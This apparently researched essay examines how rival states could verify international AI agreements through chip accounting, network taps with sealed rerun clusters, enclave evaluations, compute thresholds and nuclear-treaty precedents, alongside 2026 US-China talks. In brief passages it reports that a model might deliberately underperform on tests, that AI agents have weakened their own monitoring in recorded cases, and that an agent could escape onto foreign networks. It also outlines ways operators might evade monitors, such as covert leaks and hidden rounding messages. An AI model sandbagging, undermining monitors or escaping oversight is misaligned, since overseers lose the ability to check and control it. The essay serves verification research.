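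In a known data centre, inspectors could look for undeclared work by accounting for chip time. A site with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the jobs that inspectors have checked explain 13.9 million of them, half a million remain unexplained. Some chips may have been idle or under repair, or they may have run a job the operator didn't declare. The gap sets an upper limit on how much secret work the site can have done, but, as with plutonium that inspectors can't account for, it doesn't prove cheating.

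Hidden chips are a harder problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few places to watch. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and a state might not need a single large one, because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites.

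Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. A more advanced method would verify a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to messages from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres from the server. But each chip would be identified by a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could use another device to answer in the chip's place.

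Both methods need a reliable first count. A state could hide some of its chips before the inspectors arrived, much as North Korea left some of its plutonium out of its 1992 declaration.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six largely independent layers of evidence, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

The most direct evidence would come from features inside the AI chips. Many chips can already block software that lacks an approved signature. Some can also encrypt data while processing it and issue a signed statement of which code is running, which is called confidential computing. Such a chip could log its work for a later check. But nobody has a reliable way to show that a finished chip matches its published design, or to work out what a chip did if its owner tried to disguise the job. Harack and colleagues say new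 features might need the cooperation of Nvidia and Huawei, the leading American and Chinese designers. The new chips would then take several years to become a meaningful share of those in use.

Network taps, which copy the traffic between chips so that inspectors can check it later, would work with chips already in use. Engineers could design them purely for security, without making them fast at AI work. They would still have to build suitable taps, write software to check from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared job, and set up small, well-guarded clusters for the analysis. The strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

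Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electrical power. A power meter could show roughly how heavily a data centre was used in a month, and inspectors could compare that with the declared jobs. They would first need software that predicts how much power each job should take, and tests for code or data that an operator has designed to fool a partial rerun. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if a determined state tried to disguise the training.

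The other three layers depend on people and need no new technology. A whistleblower programme gives staff a safe way to report a violation. Its value depends on how many people know the secret. If 200 insiders each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 insiders, it would be about 18%. The real chance could be lower, because a state would pick loyal staff for a secret project, and fewer people may need to know about it as AI systems take over more research work.

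Interviews can expose inconsistent accounts, although trained staff may lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might help but warn that governments could abuse them. National intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without the rival's permission, but other governments may be unable to check the agencies' findings, as happened over Lop Nur.

The methods available today are therefore mostly the ones a neutral country would find hardest to check. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but they expect states to be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that monitoring could leak secrets or concentrate power. If a device could also switch off a rival's chips, for example, they would want several parties to approve its use.

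### Checking a computation without revealing it

A detailed design for network taps comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit where Scher and Thiergart also wrote their report. Suppose that a data centre answers a customer's request, and a rival government wants to know whether the answer came from an approved model. The check would go through seven steps:

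1. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside world. The copy goes to a tap, which handles the traffic as a stream of bits and does not interpret it.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, the kind of short digest that digital signatures rely on. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the traffic.
3. The hashes go to the monitoring side, and nothing else leaves the building. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap has sent nothing more.
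4. The operator stores the traffic and keeps a list of which hashes belong to which job. It can no longer change the record, because the altered traffic would not match the hashes.
5. Later, the monitoring side picks some hashes at random. The operator puts the matching traffic into a sealed cluster on its own site, along with the model and the settings it used.
6. Computers in the cluster check the traffic against the hashes, run the computation again and see whether they get the same answer. They also check the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on the approved list.
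7. If the computers agree with one another, the cluster reports which hashes it checked and whether there was a problem.

The monitoring side never receives the customer's question, the answer or the model. By the earlier calculation for random checks, rerunning 3,000 jobs gives a 95% chance of catching an operator who misreports one job in 1,000.

A failed check can have several meanings. If the operator can't produce the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job, or there may have been a fault. If the computers in the cluster disagree, no result leaves the cluster and an investigation begins. Cankaya does not say how the investigation should work, but points out that operators could use vague rules to pass off cheating as a malfunction.

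The rerun has to give exactly the same answer, which is difficult because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they handle together. Cankaya proposes that the operator record these details, of which only the number of requests changes during inference, and has exactly reproduced the results of a small open model, Qwen3 4B. Without exact reruns, an operator could hide messages in the small differences, much as a device can hide them in its choice of digital signature.

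An operator could also try to get data past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second, since stopping them completely is much harder. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the same leak could carry nearly two million words of text a day. The defence would therefore stop an operator from smuggling out a large model it had trained in secret, but not from secretly using one to generate text.

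The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can run a large model by themselves, so one tap on their link to the outside captures the questions and answers. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange far more data, so the tap would have to handle much faster links or surround the whole cluster. It is still unclear whether engineers can split the light on such fast links without disrupting them. The design also cannot check chips that the monitoring side doesn't know about.

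### Do both sides have to trust the same machine?

Harack and colleagues also use hashes and reruns, but they would do the reruns in a neutral data centre that the rival governments build and guard together. Operators would encrypt their data and send it there. Both sides would therefore have to trust the centre's hardware.

Cankaya doubts that rivals could ever agree on a complex chip that both trust. Researchers have shown that a chip maker can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon. This adds no parts and is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. In the MIRI design, the cluster therefore contains at least three computers, one trusted by the operator's side, one by the monitoring side and one by a third party. All receive the same input, and no result leaves the cluster unless their results match. Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such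 as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which inspectors can examine.

The three computers need a lot of processing power, but fast AI chips are the hardest to trust. Each side can use a small, simple computer to send the work to a fast chip without the operator's answer, so a tampered chip can't just repeat that answer.

The MIRI design keeps all confidential data on the operator's site, but every monitored data centre would need its own sealed cluster. Each cluster would contain computers that a foreign government had programmed and that handle the operator's most valuable secrets, so leaking even a few bits could matter. With one neutral centre, there would be fewer places to guard, but a break-in would expose many companies' secrets at once.

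Harack and colleagues estimated that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. They thought engineers might build and install the separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. Cankaya's draft aims for a system that engineers could deploy in weeks or months from parts already on sale, but leaves many engineering questions open, including how to install the taps securely. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though inspectors with enough access could do some of the same work. A few years seems the more realistic estimate for a whole system, because people have to try to break it before rivals can rely on it.

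### What the pilots have tested

Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses a method called DiFR, which allows for small rounding differences instead of requiring an exact match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) gives no results for the pilot. The company also works on memory wipes, in which a checker fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it from unpredictable locations. If the machine returns them all in time, it could not have had room for a hidden model.

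The start-up Lucid Computing runs a separate testbed on racks of older H100 chips. A team with government funding controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. This should produce better evidence than a demonstration run by the designers.

Other pilots have tested the narrower problem of how an outside body can examine a model when neither side wants to show the other its secrets. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked on one with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how the organisations reviewed and approved the test code, then ran it in a secure enclave, a protected area of an H100 chip that uses confidential computing. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's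 own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Most of that time went on agreeing what to run, while moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds.

OpenMined has since repeated the exercise with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an American institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure testing.

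All of these organisations wanted the tests to work, and none was trying to cheat. The Gemini test ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers had to trust the enclave to keep Google out. The 2024 test required trust in an Nvidia chip and in the Nvidia and Microsoft services that checked the enclave. OpenMined notes that somebody else could run those services, but the chip would still be American, which the Chinese government might not accept. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would be unwise to rely on if the United States or China were seriously trying to break it.

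The enclave tests showed that outsiders can examine a model a company hands over, but did not address whether the company had trained other models.

### Which of the IAEA's tools would carry over?

A new body would not have to wait for enclaves and taps. Krawec went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The ratings depend on how complex the tool is, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could be ready. Krawec works out three examples in detail:

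| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish incidents, audits and the results of attempts to misuse their models | Medium |
| Itemised lists of nuclear material | Confidential lists of the chips, servers, memory and cooling equipment in each data centre | Low |

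The database scores highest because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It is also the tool least likely to reveal a secret training run, since it collects information that is already public. Voluntary reporting would extend an existing practice, as developers already publish documents on their models' abilities and risks, but a company could leave out embarrassing information.

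The hardware lists score low because no organisation has the power to demand them. If states created a monitoring body, it would probably need the lists first, because it could not account for chip time without knowing how many chips there are. An article in War on the Rocks describes a jointly run technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with such lists and ask for access when the evidence suggested a violation.

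### Is compute still a good sign of danger?

Most of these proposals assume that a dangerous model takes a great deal of compute to train. Californian lawmakers made the same assumption in SB 53, an AI safety law that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) undermined that assumption in December 2026. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had produced much of the improvement.

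On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because training a dangerous model might soon take too few chips for anyone to monitor. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models, and that the strongest ones may have needed more. That user roughly estimated that training a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the latest methods. Both could be right, since better algorithms will probably let smaller clusters train models as strong as today's best later on.

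One response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold would cover more models but make secret runs harder to find. An H100 chip can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and a run of 10²⁵ about 7 million. The table shows what share of a year's chip time each run would use.

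| Chips monitored | Chip-hours in a year | Run of 10²⁶ operations | Run of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 million | 79% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1 million | 8.8 billion | 0.8% | 0.08% |

If inspectors could account for 99% of the chip time at a site with 100,000 chips, they would notice a secret run of 10²⁶ operations but could miss one of 10²⁵ in the remaining 1%. The IAEA has the same difficulty with large reprocessing plants, but the amount of material it needs to detect stays fixed, while the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling.

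Physical limits could help where accounts are inadequate. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips in groups of 128 and giving each group only a slow connection to the outside, fast enough to send out text but too slow for several groups to train one model together efficiently. By the arithmetic above, a single group could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, a sixth of the lower threshold. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

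Total spending on compute has not fallen, even though individual training runs have become smaller. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company that invents better methods needs a lot of compute for experiments and for serving customers. Monitoring total compute would therefore still reveal a leading developer, but it might miss a state that copied or stole the methods and needed compute only for the final run.

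A monitoring body could also test what a model can do, whatever its size. Scher and Thiergart name three requirements: the inspectors must test the same model that the developer uses, the test must protect both sides' secrets, and it must detect the dangerous ability. Enclaves help with the first two. The third is the hardest, because the science of such tests is young and a model might deliberately do badly. Capability tests help check declared computing but do little to find undeclared computing, because a body can't test a model that a state hasn't declared.

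Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a simpler measure in November 2026. Companies would agree to limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A monitoring body could calculate the loss for itself, using text that the developer had never seen. But Kaplan points out that the loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

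Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring the development process, by tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could notice a rapid advance that needed little extra compute. But they would be there at the company's invitation, so rival governments would probably want inspectors with a legal right to stay.

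Monitoring how developers use finished models may work better than monitoring training, because a model that took little compute to train still needs many chips to serve millions of people or run thousands of agents at once. The MIRI taps record the traffic from such use, and Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one secure data centre and monitoring that site closely. But every copy of the model would have to be in a monitored place. A state that wanted help designing a weapon or planning a cyberattack might need only a few copies, which could run on a handful of chips that no inspector knew about.

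## Could rival states come to trust an AI monitoring body?

No international body monitors AI yet, so governments have had no findings to accept or reject. The closest evidence comes from the nuclear cases, which suggest seven conditions that made monitoring results easier for rivals to believe. The table gives a nuclear example of each condition and the nearest equivalent in AI.

| Condition | Nuclear case | Nearest AI equivalent, December 2026 |
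|---|---|---|
| Independent means of checking | Stations outside Russia located the Kara Sea event | Satellite images of data centres |
| A jointly tested method | American and Soviet scientists measured each other's explosions in 1988 | Tests between companies and friendly governments |
| Instruments open to both sides | Staff from Vienna certified stations in Nevada and China | Prototypes from private companies |
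| Equal access to data | Every signatory receives the test-ban recordings | None |
| A verdict kept apart from measurement | Vienna reported the Lop Nur signals but left the judgement to governments | None |
| Credible staff | Spying through UNSCOM gave Iraq a real grievance | Evaluators whom AI companies invite in |
| An agreed definition of a violation | The 1974 treaty set a limit of 150 kilotons | None |

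### What governments can check for themselves

The United States could accept that the Kara Sea event was an earthquake partly because it did not depend on Russian instruments. A government can also check the size of a rival's AI effort from outside. War on the Rocks calls computing "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power supplies are easy to see. But governments would need instruments inside the data centres to learn what the chips are doing, just as they needed instruments on site to check the enrichment limits in the 2015 Iran deal.

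American officials also have a rough idea of how many advanced chips China buys legally, because exporters need licences. That check is getting weaker. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Export controls may slow China's AI work, but they also push China towards making its own chips, which outsiders will find harder to count and a monitoring body would struggle to trace.

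### Chips that the other side made

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for China to stay within American export limits. The US government had agreed to let sales resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to report their location, and said that, according to American experts, the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch, but Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

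Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the chip, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese officials really feared, but better evidence of how easily a government can make such a charge. Nvidia could deny the accusation but could not disprove it, because nobody can reliably show that a finished chip matches its published design.

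Researchers want monitoring to include the remote location checks that alarmed the regulator. A Chinese official could reasonably see the results as a list of targets. The US government also distrusts Chinese technology, and in 2022 it barred new Huawei telecoms equipment from the American market on security grounds.

A monitoring device that contained an advanced chip would be identified with the country of the chip's maker. Devices made of simple parts, which both sides can take apart, are more likely to pass both governments' security reviews. AI also brings a difficulty that nuclear monitoring never had, because AI agents have weakened their own monitoring in recorded cases.

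### A method that both sides have tried to break

In the 1988 experiment, both sides learned how well their methods measured an explosion whose yield the host knew. The AI pilots so far have involved partners who wanted the test to succeed. Even that kind of cooperation can be hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that two American rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

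An AI version of the 1988 experiment could be fairly simple. Each government would run a mix of ordinary computing jobs and disguised forbidden ones on its own soil, while the other side's specialists tried to pick out the forbidden ones. If the specialists caught all 29 of 29 disguised jobs, both governments could be 95% confident that the method catches at least 90% of such jobs, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The result would apply only to the disguises tried, so each side would have a reason to hold back its best one. Even so, both governments would have an estimate of the method's error rate before either had to accuse the other.

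Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which areas of research the United States and China could share without helping each other build dangerous systems or giving away secrets. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. A method for checking a computation does little to improve the model being checked, and it is more useful if the rival also trusts it.

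Rivals have already developed at least one verification idea together. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the China Institute of Atomic Energy has built an AI system to distinguish real warheads from decoys, using a protocol that Chinese and American scientists had proposed jointly more than a decade earlier. The developers had to train the system on sensitive data, including the specifications of real warheads. Foreign inspectors could hardly be allowed to see those data, so they would have trouble checking that the system hadn't been trained to accept a particular decoy. Even with a jointly designed protocol, inspectors would still need to trust the machine that carries it out.

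### Secret data, shared results

An AI monitoring body would have to keep most of its data secret, as the IAEA does, because traffic inside a data centre contains customers' questions and the developer's methods. Governments could still have equal access to the results, such as whether a sampled computation passed its check.

But the secrecy makes it harder to separate measurement from judgements about compliance. CTBTO staff can decline to say what caused a signal because any signatory can analyse the recording itself. If an AI body withheld its data and also declined to interpret them, other governments would learn almost nothing. It would have to go further than the CTBTO and publish a technical reading, for example that the declared jobs explained 97% of the chip time at a site. Governments would then decide whether the other 3% was a violation or a maintenance problem.

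If each rival supplied a computer to the sealed cluster, its officials could rely on their own machine for the technical reading. Countries that supplied no computer would have to trust the staff or the agreement between rivals.

An AI monitoring body would have trouble recruiting staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) stresses that governing bodies need strong technical expertise because AI changes so fast. Most people with that expertise work for the companies the body would inspect, or hope to. If the body limited how long they could stay, as the CTBTO does, many would go back to those companies with knowledge of their competitors' sites. Long bans on joining an inspected company would reduce that risk but make the jobs less attractive. Under a bilateral agreement, the United States and China could avoid the problem by each sending its own government's inspectors,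 as Washington and Moscow did under the 1987 missile treaty.

### What would count as a violation?

Instruments can help judge compliance only with a written rule. When President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed that AI should have at least "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they had not defined the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

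They were more specific about military use. Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Compliance with this would be very difficult to monitor. Suppose an AI system selects a target and an officer approves it two seconds later. A human was involved, but no outside instrument could show whether the officer had considered the target or simply approved it. The relevant records would also be among the most secret that either country holds.

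A limit on the operations in a training run would be much easier to check, but it may not track how dangerous a model is, as Anthropic's figures on recent Claude models suggest. Negotiators therefore have to choose between rules that address their real concern and rules that inspectors can test. Nuclear negotiators faced a milder version of this choice. The 150-kiloton limit was an indirect way to constrain weapons, but yield was closely related to what the two sides cared about, and the underlying physics did not change while the treaty was in force.

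### When inspection endangers the host

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must show enough of a state's arms to prove that it is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information against it. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the states will not reach a deal, even one that would benefit both. They find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

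A simple calculation shows how much openness an agreement might need. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses C if it is caught, and that inspectors detect cheating with probability d. Cheating does not pay on average if

d > G / (G + C)

To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch more than half of it if the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, and more than 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. Some officials in both countries believe that the first state with a far superior AI could dominate the others. They would see the gain from cheating as enormous and demand near-certain detection, which requires a lot of access.

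Giving inspectors access is also unusually dangerous. A government that stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips, whereas one that stole a warhead design would still need plutonium and factories to build the weapon. An inspection could reveal research methods, or the cooling and power systems that a saboteur would want to attack. Iran similarly argues that nuclear inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets.

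Information leaks through friendly contacts. According to the American Foreign Service Association, the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including Lop Nur. What they learned about the rock and tunnel depths later allowed the United States to estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. A Chinese official could cite this as proof that visitors are spies. But better information can also protect the host, as the dispute over Soviet yields showed.

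The trade-off is less severe where technology can separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. An information barrier did this for plutonium, and hashes and sealed clusters could do it for a declared computation. These tools help little with undeclared sites. To confirm that a suspicious building is not a secret data centre, inspectors have to enter it or monitor it closely from outside. If it turns out to be a military command post, the host has exposed a military secret even though it broke no rule. Any agreement would need a procedure for such visits, and the test-ban negotiators of the early 1960s failed to settle on one.

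### What scientists have managed without a treaty

The best evidence for optimism is that specialists from hostile countries have repeatedly worked on verification before their governments agreed on anything. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes how this began between the United States and China after their political opening in the early 1970s in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. He writes that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn from the United States, which was far ahead and wanted to resume a collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted.

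In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on accounting for nuclear material and monitoring arms agreements, and in 1998 they jointly demonstrated their methods in Beijing. Both sides learned useful techniques, and the people involved got to know each other. The programme ended soon after the demonstration, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A joint programme on AI would face the same risk, since American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying their models.

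Researchers have been freer than officials to keep cooperating. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the American and Chinese governments do not coordinate on AI regulation, standards or enforcement, but joint research on how to govern AI has intensified. In March 2026, for example, the Safe AI Forum, an American group, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for advanced models.

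That November the forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 12 researchers from the United States, China and Europe. It draws on past cooperation and examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check. The paper discusses approaches based on oversight, such as an audit of a developer's records; on proof, such as a cryptographic check on a computation; and on infrastructure, such as a tap on a data-centre cable. The researchers regard the three as complementary, and say that methods acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

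The 2026 paper matters mostly because Chinese and American specialists agreed on a common vocabulary. Seismologists needed years to reach that point in the Group of Scientific Experts, but governments had sent them and gave them access to national stations. The Chinese and American specialists cannot offer anybody access to a data centre, so whether their work has any practical result depends on the two governments.

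### The talks of 2026

After the summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit but Washington had not. An earlier round of talks, which began in Geneva in 2024, had lapsed.

On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The US side kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two countries held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Trade officials know little about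 AI safety, but their talks had momentum and the attention of both leaders.

Both governments confirmed the incident channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that week, but the texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show small differences between their statements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI" dialogue and expected it "in November". The Chinese text did not use the term "super intelligence", although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

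On 10 November Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place, apart from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

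An incident channel differs from monitoring because each government would choose what to report, much as countries sent one another their own measurements in the seismologists' trial of 1984. A government might warn its rival about an AI agent that had escaped onto foreign networks, because the rival would soon notice anyway. It would have less reason to report a dangerous ability it had found in its own unreleased model. The channel could still be useful later, since a monitoring body would need someone to call when a measurement looked wrong.

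Neither leader has proposed anything stronger. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. At the meeting, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump told the Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed strong regulation of the technology. These positions leave room for a bilateral arrangement on incidents but very little for an international inspectorate.

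On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The nuclear test-ban treaty took more than two years to negotiate, after two decades of technical preparation, so a year is probably enough for a statement of principles but not for a working inspectorate.

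### A false report about a ship

An incident in spring 2026 suggests another use for facts that both sides accept. According to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), American forces came close to intercepting a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report said it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had written at least part of it and that the claim was a chatbot's mistake.

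Nobody intended this error, but a person or an AI system could invent a similar claim to set the two governments against each other. They might allege, for example, that a known Chinese data centre was secretly training a military model. If both governments already accepted a signed record of the site's computations, officials could check the allegation against that record before they acted. The forger would then have to corrupt the record as well, and the other side would hold a copy.

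This protection is limited to what is on record. The IAEA's accounts could show whether declared nuclear material was missing, but not what a particular ship was carrying. Similarly, an AI monitoring body could not refute a false report about a data centre it had never heard of. Security experts from both countries have also called for a military hotline so that neither side mistakes an AI accident for a deliberate attack. Officials could use it to ask questions quickly, though they would still have to decide whether to believe the answers.

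### An agency, or separate steps?

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" have circulated since at least May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need such a body to inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement to stop dangerous advances until developers can make them safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban some research, and monitors would track chips to verify compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

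The IAEA is an awkward model for an AI monitoring body because it mainly checks states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the two strongest AI powers first. The IAEA also offers its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that AI agreements could attract members by sharing safe applications. China would benefit most from access to advanced chips, which the United States is restricting. The IAEA's powers also grew slowly, and it had existed for 40 years before the Additional Protocol let inspectors look much beyond declared sites.

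Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks binding agreements between the United States and China are probably impossible for now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two exchange warnings and testing methods. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He also warns against trading safety measures for looser chip controls, because a country that made its systems safer only as a concession would do it badly.

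Sheehan does not expect the United States and China to trust each other. The Americans can't take a Chinese official's word that his government takes a risk seriously, but a long technical conversation will often show whether anyone has worked on the problem. Such a conversation is useful evidence about competence but much weaker evidence about a secret project, because officials could describe their public work on safety fluently and know nothing about what the military was doing.

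In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent for restraint without verification when both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it, since each already thought the policy was in its own interest.

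Whether such steps are enough depends on how much states must give up for safety. A government loses little by testing whether its models can design a pathogen, and it benefits even if its rival does nothing, so it does not need to inspect its rival. Slowing down a training programme carries more risk. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could leave them at a disadvantage. If safety comes to require that kind of sacrifice, parallel steps will probably fail when they are most needed.

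The two approaches are compatible if the modest steps include work on verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, but only with preparation. Researchers would need to develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private data. Governments would also need to set up an incomplete monitoring system early, with enough legal authority and practice to close the gaps quickly once they had the political will.

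The test-ban network grew in roughly this way. Some people in the AI industry already want equivalent tools for AI. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools that would help humanity pace automated AI development. A joint test of such tools would need far less agreement than a treaty, because neither country would have to stop training AI models.
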